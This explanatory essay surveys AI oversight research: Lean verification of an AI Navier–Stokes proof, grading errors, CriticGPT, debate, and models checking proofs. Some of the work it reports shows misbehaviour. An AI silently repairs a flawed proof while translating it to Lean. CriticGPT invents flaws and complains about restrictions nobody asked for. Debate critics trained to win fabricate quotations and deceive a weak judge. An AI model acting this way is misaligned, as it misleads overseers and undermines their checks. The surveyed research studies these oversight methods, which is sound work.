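In the most extreme mismatch, the formal library leaves out the paper's subject. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its Lean library proves theorems about sequences and functions of real numbers, but nothing in it represents the Navier–Stokes equations. It takes the facts about fluids as assumptions. The paper discloses this, but someone who saw only that its statements were verified in Lean could easily think Lean had also checked the connection to fluids.

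A valid theorem can also be narrower than the problem associated with it. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of its 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. A formal proof of a special case is sound, but it leaves the general problem open. If a description of the result confuses the two, Lean can't detect the mistake, because it checks only the formal proof.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

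On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). It released a paper and a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines. The theorem concerns the forced Navier–Stokes equations, in which an external force acts on the fluid. *The Positive Defect Problem* identifies the result with statements C and D in the official formulation of the prize problem.

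However, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says that the result is for the forced version, which mathematicians expected to be much easier, and not the unforced Millennium Problem. It also reports a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one. OpenAI proved the theorem that Lean checked, but no proof checker can determine whether that theorem is what people meant by "the Navier–Stokes problem", because that depends on the problem's wording and history. In November, Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for the unforced equations, with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines.

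In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean proof with the argument in OpenAI's paper and found that they differ. They accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the formal proof does not guarantee that the written one is correct, because an AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds whenever it produces any valid proof of the same theorem.

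They demonstrate this with the theorem that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a false proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This factorization is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the product is −1 but *p*(0) is 1. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who took the successful Lean check as approval of the original argument would have accepted a false proof.

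One difference between the paper and the Lean code in the Navier–Stokes work concerns Lemma 8.6. The lemma is about the equation *Nφ* = *F* on a two-dimensional torus (a square with its opposite edges joined), where *N* takes the derivative in a fixed direction. In the paper, bounds on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are enough to bound the solution *φ* and its first *m* derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires bounds on the first *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*.

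The extra derivative comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both break *F* into waves with frequencies *k*. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of each wave is at most a constant divided by |*k*|ᵐ⁺⁴. Solving the equation can multiply a wave by about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives can multiply it by another |*k*|ᵐ. What remains is about

|*k*|ᵐ × |*k*| / |*k*|ᵐ⁺⁴ = 1 / |*k*|³.

In two dimensions, the sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite if the power is greater than 2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a power of 4, which requires one more derivative.

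This calculation supports the paper's estimate, so the mismatch looks harmless. The Lean proof reaches the final theorem using the weaker, five-derivative estimate, so the theorem doesn't need the stronger, four-derivative one. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate elsewhere would have to check it by hand, as above, because Lean has checked only the five-derivative version.

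The other main example is harder to resolve. The paper bounds the effect of pressure in a large region using one quantity, *B*, while the Lean version also uses a second quantity, *A*, and reaches its bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues show that the paper's own relation between *A* and *B* is not enough to derive the published bound from the Lean one, so the Lean proof would not reveal an error in the published bound.

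Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop, so no algorithm can translate every possible text faithfully. This is less discouraging for a particular paper, because authors can remove an ambiguity when someone points it out, and reviewers can compare the lemmas that matter most. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to examine Lemma 8.6, it found the difference in under three and a half minutes. This shows that AI can help with a targeted comparison, but not that it would find every mismatch in a long paper.

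Such mismatches matter less to readers who need only the theorem, since they can rely on the Lean version and ignore the paper. Readers who want to understand why the theorem is true, or reuse part of the argument, need a correct written proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes another proof that appeared mainly as Lean code, reportedly 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note.

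Automatic translation into Lean may also hide errors from anyone trying to count them. If an AI system repairs a flawed argument while translating it and doesn't report the repair, readers see only a successful check. The share of papers whose theorems pass in Lean could then be much higher than the share whose written proofs are correct.

### Correct answers marked as errors

Like HumanEval, *TheoPhysEval* (2026) had some faulty reference solutions. The test consists of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right. Graders had at first marked several of those 49 wrong, but Chandra and colleagues found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

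This can greatly distort the measured error rate of a strong system. Let *e* be the system's true error rate and *r* the share of reference solutions that are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent and never produce the same wrong answer, the share of answers that graders mark wrong is

*e* + (1 − *e*)*r*.

Suppose 6% of the reference solutions are wrong:

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
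|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 50% | 2% |
| Measured error rate | 53% | 7.9% |
| Share of marked errors that are actually correct answers | about 6% | about 75% |

The faulty references hardly affect the weaker system's result, but they make the stronger system's error rate look almost four times as high as it is. A researcher studying the stronger system's "errors" to learn how it fails would mostly be looking at correct answers. References that were good enough for testing older models can therefore be inadequate for testing stronger ones.

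Measured error rates can also be too low. An AI system may have learned a mistaken method from the same books and papers used by the person who wrote the reference answer. If both reach the same wrong answer, the grader marks it correct. People tend to recheck a reference answer when the system disagrees with it, so they fix cases where a correct answer was marked wrong but miss the shared mistakes. Each round of corrections therefore makes the system look better. To avoid this bias, graders would also have to recheck a random sample of the answers they had marked correct.

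Grading whole proofs is also difficult because there is often no complete list of their errors. Barkallah and colleagues built another benchmark from 100 research papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. Any problem a checker reports that is not on this list counts as a false alarm, although it may be a real error that nobody has disclosed. The researchers therefore treat their false alarm figures for these papers as upper limits.

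Castillo-Ramirez's experience suggests that undisclosed errors are common. He used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own field, and it flagged mistakes in five of them. He confirmed that the mistakes in all five were real, and some were counterexamples to the stated theorems. One was a faulty step in a proof in his own 2023 paper, which his co-author had noticed a few months earlier. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers, so his count, like the count of OpenAI's withdrawals, is only a minimum.

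## Experiments with critiques and debate as aids to a weaker judge

Castillo-Ramirez could confirm the mistakes that AI found in published papers because he works in that field, but someone overseeing a narrowly superhuman system may not know enough to tell good criticism of its answers from bad. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether such people, or weaker AI models standing in for them, judge answers better when another model criticises the answers or argues against them. They often do, but the critic models also report flaws that don't exist, and their criticism did not significantly help people in a test on very hard programs.

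### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts use the oversight method being tested to supervise a model that knows more than they do. Experts who know more than the model then evaluate the result. For example, laypeople might supervise a model that gives medical advice, and doctors might score its answers. The method works if it brings the laypeople's verdicts close to the doctors'.

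Cotra suggested this in 2021, in the proposal that introduced the phrase "narrowly superhuman". One reader objected that a project that measures success by human approval will reward a model for looking good. The reader compared the non-experts to a business owner whose lawyer drafts a contract. The lawyer knows the law but not exactly what the owner wants, and the owner can't tell whether the contract provides it. Businesses have had this problem for centuries without finding a good solution.

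The reader therefore wanted the experts to take no part in training, not even by supplying data. Cotra agreed, and said she should have emphasised this more. If the model learned from doctors' judgements, a good score from doctors wouldn't show that laypeople could have trained it without them.

Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2022, using multiple-choice questions from QuALITY and from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that in this experiment, people and a model working together were more accurate than either was alone. The result was encouraging, but choosing among a few listed answers is much easier than finding an unknown flaw in a long program.

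Sandwiching also requires experts who are still better than the model. Cotra hoped that a method that worked in several fields, and for overseers of varying ability, would keep working after the model overtook the best experts. That is plausible if the model is only slightly better than they are, but even then no expert could confirm it.

### How CriticGPT learned from inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write criticisms of code. They wanted examples in which somebody already knew what was wrong, so they paid programmers to create them:

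1. A programmer took code written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. The programmer ran an existing AI critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same programmer ranked three AI-written critiques of the code and a fourth based on their own description.
4. McAleese and colleagues used the rankings to train CriticGPT through RLHF.

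CriticGPT was therefore rewarded for predicted human approval, not for the number of bugs it found. But the people ranking the critiques were much better informed than ordinary reviewers, because they had inserted the bugs themselves. As OpenAI explained when it announced CriticGPT, this made it easy for them to tell whether a critique had caught the bug. Raters also agreed with each other more often when they had a known bug to refer to. When McAleese and colleagues left the altered code out of training, the critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, at least according to automatic grading by GPT-4.

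ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called /safedir. The function checked whether the file's location began with those characters, so a file in /safedir2 would also have passed. CriticGPT identified this security hole. It also flagged as a problem that the function opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else.

### What the critic added

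For comparison, McAleese and colleagues asked programmers from the pool that helped to train ChatGPT to review code themselves. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the human reviews being short, and to a lesser extent to reviewers being unfamiliar with particular software libraries and some bugs being difficult.

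They also trained separate classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A model may therefore find a flaw when asked to write a critique, even if it fails to recognise the code as bad when asked to classify it.

People who started from CriticGPT's draft could delete, edit or add comments. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and more than unaided people did. They also reported fewer invented flaws and trivial complaints than CriticGPT, though more than unaided people. On natural bugs, raters preferred these joint reviews to unaided human reviews 60% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to unaided human reviews 63% of the time. Both gains were modest, since 50% would mean no preference. Adding a person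 helped mainly by removing some of CriticGPT's false claims.

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues can adjust this balance by having CriticGPT write 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest sum of its reward-model score and a bonus for each passage it criticises. A larger bonus produces longer lists. The researchers do not know what size of bonus would be best for people whose verdicts train another model.

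The inserted bugs in this experiment were more serious and harder to catch than the natural ones, although planted errors may often be easier to catch. The natural bugs were ones that a ChatGPT rater had already noticed, which selected for easy ones. Neither set represents the natural errors that people miss.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, people looked at the answer again with the critique in front of them, and in 24% of these cases they decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who re-examined "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT clearly directed people to some errors that the first rater had missed, but the two percentages are not directly comparable,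 because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some people may also have accepted a complaint because it sounded convincing.

The least encouraging result came from difficult competition problems. People had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, and could not run either. An early critic gave them no significant help. McAleese and colleagues had to sample ChatGPT many times to get any correct programs, while the critic had only one attempt at each program. They suspect the critic failed because it used less computation, but did not test whether more would have helped. Of their tests, this one came closest to overseeing a narrowly superhuman system, because people found the correct and incorrect programs hard to tell apart.

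### Code review after CriticGPT

CriticGPT read short pieces of code in isolation. By October 2025, a successor was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI, with access to the rest of each project and the ability to run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain why they made this reviewer report fewer bugs than it could. Programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, so a comment is worth making only if

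*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0,

where *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the extra damage from a false alarm. Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. If the bug would waste an hour, the comment is worth making when its chance of being correct is above about 21%. If the bug would waste only 10 minutes, the chance has to be above 75%.

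In training, Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes, because no programmer has to read the alarms. They therefore warn against using the same checker for training and for flagging mistakes to programmers.

Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. For code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the figure was 46%. These figures don't measure how often the comments were correct, because a programmer may ignore a valid comment or act on a mistaken one.

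The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code, and that share fell faster for Codex's code as the reviewer's computation was reduced. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it may miss some of its own mistakes for the same reason it made them. The test could not measure how often this happens, because it included only bugs that people had already confirmed.

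None of this shows that better reviews lead to better-trained models. McAleese and colleagues made that assumption because training separate models with and without the critics' help would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that critics could introduce consistent biases into people's verdicts, which training might reinforce.

### Debate and consultancy

A critic's complaint may be wrong, so a judge might want to hear a reply. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a judge, who is a person or a weaker model. Each system defends a different answer and gets a reward for winning. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that both systems would learn to argue for true answers. The judge would only have to settle the smaller points on which the debaters disagree, rather than solve the whole problem.

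Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. The experimenters told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. When both the consultant and the judge were human, many of the judges' mistakes came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

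That is a weak baseline for judging debate, since a developer would not normally tell a model to defend a falsehood. Many of the early successes also depended on information hidden from the judge. The debaters could quote from a story the judge had never read, so debate may have helped simply by showing the judge the relevant passage. When judges could read everything themselves, the benefit was smaller or absent.

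### Debate as a source of training rewards

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) removed both of these advantages. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the answer was right. Under consultancy, the proposer argued for its own answer. Under debate, a second copy of the stronger model also reviewed the answer and could agree or disagree with it. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known correct answers.

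Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones, so a judge that accepted every answer would score poorly.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
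| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, debate cut the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed the rate of false alarms. Reducing false acceptances is more useful for training than reducing false alarms, because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to repeat the mistake. Hearing only the proposer's defence made judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

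Debate worked where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the answer itself 67–82% of the time under consultancy but only 16–31% under debate, where it tended to summarise the two sides' claims.

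A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit. In the successful pairings, 94–99% of verdicts stayed the same when the two sides could reply to each other. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate in the successful pairing, so debate's advantage did not come merely from using more computation.

The successful judges scored within three points of the critic. In effect, they adopted the critic's opinion. A developer could have done about as well by using the critic's verdict directly, as long as the critic was honest. The critics' errors were mostly failures to object to wrong answers, and a judge who relies on the critic will miss those answers too.

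Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the successful ones also used the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues tested only whether debate gives more accurate labels and did not train a model on them.

### People and AI models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested debate on people as well. Across five experiments, 507 participants had to choose the true statement from a pair about a scientific or technological development. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded research into such flights and then decided they were not viable.

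Participants gave an answer, read an argument, and answered again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words. After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked one group about a different aspect of the same development, to see whether people had learned something more general.

| | Participants | Correct before | Correct after | Adjusted *p* |
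|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

In the debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, which is good evidence that the debates helped. But people who had read a debate still did only a little better than the 50% they would have got by guessing. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group, and the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance with groups of this size.

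The gain on related questions was not significant. Carro and colleagues argue that the benefit carried over because the two debate groups ended with nearly the same accuracy. However, the uncertainty range for the difference between the groups runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, which is too wide to show whether the benefit carried over.

Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68. An overseer who hears only the system's own case may therefore become more confident in a wrong answer.

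Combining several people's verdicts seemed to help. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and gave more weight to the more confident members' votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards.

The results for AI judges were more mixed than the study's title suggests. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may have been due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were far more accurate than the human judges, before and after the debates. People gained more from the debates partly because they began with less knowledge, whereas the two models' training data probably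 included the relevant facts.

These were short factual questions, and the researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources without having experts check them. A flaw in a long technical argument would probably be much harder for a non-expert to judge from 600 words of debate.

### When the critic wants to win

The models in these two studies followed instructions to review or argue. Training them to win could make them better at exposing errors or at manipulating the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found both effects in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The solver got a higher reward when the judge accepted its answer, and the critic got a higher reward when the judge rejected it.

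The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode these instructions, and late in training the critics rarely conceded.

In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

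Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, which made it easier to fool. The critic then often made up quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Giving the solver a chance to reply made the judge more accurate. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that replies made no difference, perhaps because their critics had not been trained in a way that rewarded bluffing.

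### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate works best when one side can point to a specific mistake. Suppose an AI system gives a 1,000-step argument that a reactor design is safe, and one step is wrong. Its opponent has run a simulation in which the reactor overheated, so it has good reason to doubt the conclusion. But neither side can find the faulty step, so the opponent can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere.

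An opponent could give the same reply to a sound argument, so a judge who accepts general doubt as a rebuttal would have to reject every long argument, including the good ones. But a judge who insists on a specific flaw would accept the bad argument. This dilemma, called the obfuscated-arguments problem, gives a dishonest debater an advantage, because writing an argument with a well-hidden flaw can take far less computation than finding the flaw.

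Checking a random sample of steps doesn't help much. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and the judge can check 50, the chance of finding it is 5%. Many people could share the checking, but they may not judge individual steps reliably. Zhang and colleagues describe 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each person saw only one step of an argument. Participants flagged some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

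In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which does not require anyone to locate the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these estimates and argues that it is too high or too low. The two sides repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach a question the judge can answer.

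In the reactor example, the estimator might give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge should not accept the conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate was wrong, which it can't do reliably because it can't identify the faulty step either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent uses. A dishonest debater can no longer win just by posing a problem that is too hard for anyone to solve. The proof assumes that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions hold despite small errors in the estimates. A sound chain of 1,000 steps is not stable in this sense. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% probability, the whole chain also gets only 37%, even though every step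 is correct. A claim supported by several independent lines of evidence is more likely to qualify, because a small doubt about one of them matters less.

The theorem shows that a winning honest strategy exists, but training might not find it. Mistakes by the judge are a further risk for debate in general. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which Voudouris and colleagues show that a dishonest debater could win by steering the argument towards questions that the judge systematically gets wrong. Voudouris and colleagues suggest using a varied group of judges, which would help only if the judges did not all make the same mistakes.

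## Tests of AI models as checkers of other models

Debate and critiques are fairly elaborate ways to use a second model. Developers more often just ask it whether an answer is right, and treat a yes as evidence that it is. Experiments from 2026 show that a yes from a good checker makes an error less likely. But extra checks add much less than one would expect from their number, because models keep missing the same errors.

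### How well single models judge proofs

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as judges of 888 AI-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral problems. Experts with PhD-level training had read each proof to the end and separated errors that invalidate the proof from errors that a small correction would fix. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | False acceptance rate | False alarm rate | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason | Effect of acceptance on the odds of a flaw |
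|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% | × 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% | × 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% | × 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.3% | 4.8% | 32.0% | × 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% | × 0.64 |

The last column uses the earlier arithmetic of review, where a factor of 1 means that a model's acceptance gives no information about whether a proof is flawed. If half of a set of proofs are flawed, about 25% of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepts will be flawed, compared with about 39% for Claude Opus 4.8. These rates are probably worse than a developer would see on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues favoured proofs on which a smaller model had given different verdicts in repeated checks.

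GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the flawed proofs but correctly explained the flaw in only 55%. A wrong explanation does little harm if the verdict is used only to accept or reject the proof, but if another model uses the explanation to revise the proof, it will fix the wrong step.

Models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 on 31 doctoral-level problems. But a model may miss errors in other proofs that it rarely makes in its own. GPT-5.5's own proofs failed most often because it chose a bad strategy or misread the problem. Most of the flawed proofs it accepted contained unjustified steps or false claims, which were less common in its own proofs. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all over harmless omissions or notation.

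### Prompts that look for particular errors

Smaller models can sometimes match larger ones if their instructions specify what to look for. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on three sets of olympiad-level proofs that people had graded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models rejected correct proofs about as often as the frontier models but accepted flawed ones about 13 percentage points more often.

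The smaller models' explanations showed two common ways of missing a flaw. Sometimes the checker repeated the faulty reasoning and endorsed it. Other times it filled in a missing argument itself and passed the proof as if the argument had been there.

Naik and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search for prompts that would prevent this. One prompt tells the model to try to disprove every lemma with a small counterexample. Another uses the model's habit of filling gaps by telling it to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs repairs. With 12 prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found at least 135 of the errors in 140 flawed proofs. It found only 108 with the strictest prompt alone, so the variety helped. GPT-5 Mini had identified the errors using reference solutions, and the researchers checked 15 of its descriptions by hand.

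Rejecting a proof whenever any of the 12 prompts finds a fault would discard many correct proofs, since individual prompts rejected up to 37% of them. The final version therefore uses eight different prompts in 12 calls, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it. On one of the three datasets, ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than that of the frontier models. The share of proofs that received the same verdict in three repeated runs also rose, from 77% to 92%.

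The comparison is a little unfair to the frontier models, because they had one call per verdict instead of 12 and might improve with these prompts. Still, the smaller models could find many errors that they missed when asked a general question. The prompt writer needs to know which kinds of error to expect, which is easier for olympiad proofs than for kinds of work that people have never graded.

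### Proofs rewritten in small steps

Barkallah and colleagues change the proof instead of the question. A model rewrites the proof as short modules, each stating its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument between them. A checker reads one module at a time and takes the earlier results that module relies on as given. Another model call then combines the complaints into a verdict and can discard trivial ones. The modules are structured like a formal proof but written in ordinary language, so a computer can't guarantee that the steps are valid.

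They expected this to help because models get worse at a task as their input gets longer. On competition proofs, the amount of text in each check did not grow with the length of the proof. Isolating a step also makes some errors easier to see. The checker caught the olympiad error described earlier, about a number and its negative, because the weaker result appeared in the module beside the stronger claim that depended on it.

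The gains varied across three datasets:

- On 200 AI-written proofs of competition problems, eight runs of either this method or an ordinary check found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the new method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps.
- On the 100 research papers described earlier, the new method found more of the known errors and raised fewer unmatched complaints. Roughly 40% of the errors still escaped after eight runs.
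- On the First Proof sample, one run found 66% of the errors that experts had marked, compared with 54% for an ordinary check. About three quarters of the complaints were correct with either method.

The difference on the First Proof sample is about three errors out of 24, so it could be due to chance. The rewriting is also a weak point because a model may introduce an error or silently repair one, as can happen when a model translates a proof into Lean. Barkallah and colleagues add a step that compares the two versions and corrects differences, but a model makes that comparison too.

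### The arithmetic of repeated checks

The simplest way to make a checker stricter is to run it several times and accept a proof only if every pass accepts it. Suppose that each pass misses a flaw 30% of the time and wrongly rejects 5% of correct proofs. If the passes are independent, eight passes all miss the flaw less than once in 10,000 times (0.3⁸), but all eight accept a correct proof only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The table compares this rule with a vote like Naik and colleagues', and adds a case in which 10% of flaws can't be detected by any pass.

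| Rule for accepting a proof | Flawed proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted if 10% of flaws are invisible | Correct proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass accepts it | 30% | 37% | 95% |
| All eight passes accept it | 0.007% | 10% | 66% |
| At least eight of 12 passes accept it | 0.9% | 11% | over 99.9% |

With independent passes, the vote would catch about 99% of flaws and still keep nearly every correct proof, so a developer would seldom need unanimity. With invisible flaws, the two stricter rules let through almost the same share of errors. If *h* is the share of flaws that are invisible and *m* is the chance that one pass misses any other flaw, then *k* unanimous passes accept

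*h* + (1 − *h*)*mᵏ*

of the flawed proofs. More passes shrink only the second term.

In practice, a checker's passes over the same proof can be far from independent, as Kong and colleagues' own checker shows. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, and counted a proof as accepted only if all eight of the model's passes accepted it. They then tested the checker on 94 proofs kept out of training.

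| | One pass | All eight passes | All eight, if passes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs accepted | 23.0% | 15.0% | under 0.001% |
| Correct proofs accepted | 81.4% | 79.4% | 19% |

The passes mostly made the same mistakes, both in missing flaws and in rejecting correct proofs. These results would fit a checker that never detects about 15% of flaws and misses each of the others about 9% of the time, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only 94 proofs. Requiring every pass to accept a proof was still worthwhile. It removed about a third of the false acceptances, and it rejected very few additional correct proofs because the passes tended to reject the same ones.

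Barkallah and colleagues similarly found that repeating an ordinary check on the First Proof sample hardly increased the number of errors detected, while repeating their own method raised the share detected from 66% to 71%. Running a checker again helps with flaws that it detects only some of the time, but a developer has to change the prompt, the form of the proof or the checker to find flaws that it always misses.

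### Errors that different models share

Using several models would solve the problem if each missed different flaws. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, includes a test of 11 models on 200 mathematics preprints. The preprints contained 717 known issues, most of them identified from the authors' later corrections. GPT-6 Astra found 77% of the issues, including 45 of the 47 serious ones, and the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 54%.

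All 11 models missed the same 72 issues, which is 10% of the total. If their misses were independent, the share missed by all of them would be the product of their miss rates, which is below 0.1%, or less than one issue.

That overstates the danger somewhat, because 57 of the 72 were minor and only one was serious. Some models may have noticed minor issues but judged them too minor to report. The test also counted only how many known issues each model found, with no penalty for false alarms. This favoured GPT-6 Astra, which reported about 15 issues per paper while the others reported between two and seven. Even so, GPT-6 Astra alone found more issues (555) than the six open-weight models combined (526).

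Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the overlap between pairs of models. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims in five datasets were true, and counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

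*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from the models' tendency to err on the same claims. On average, both models accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Independent errors would account for 9.3 percentage points of that and correlation for the other 4.0. The correlation was 0.25. These figures are adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes too often. Without the adjustment, both models accepted 30.2% of the false claims.

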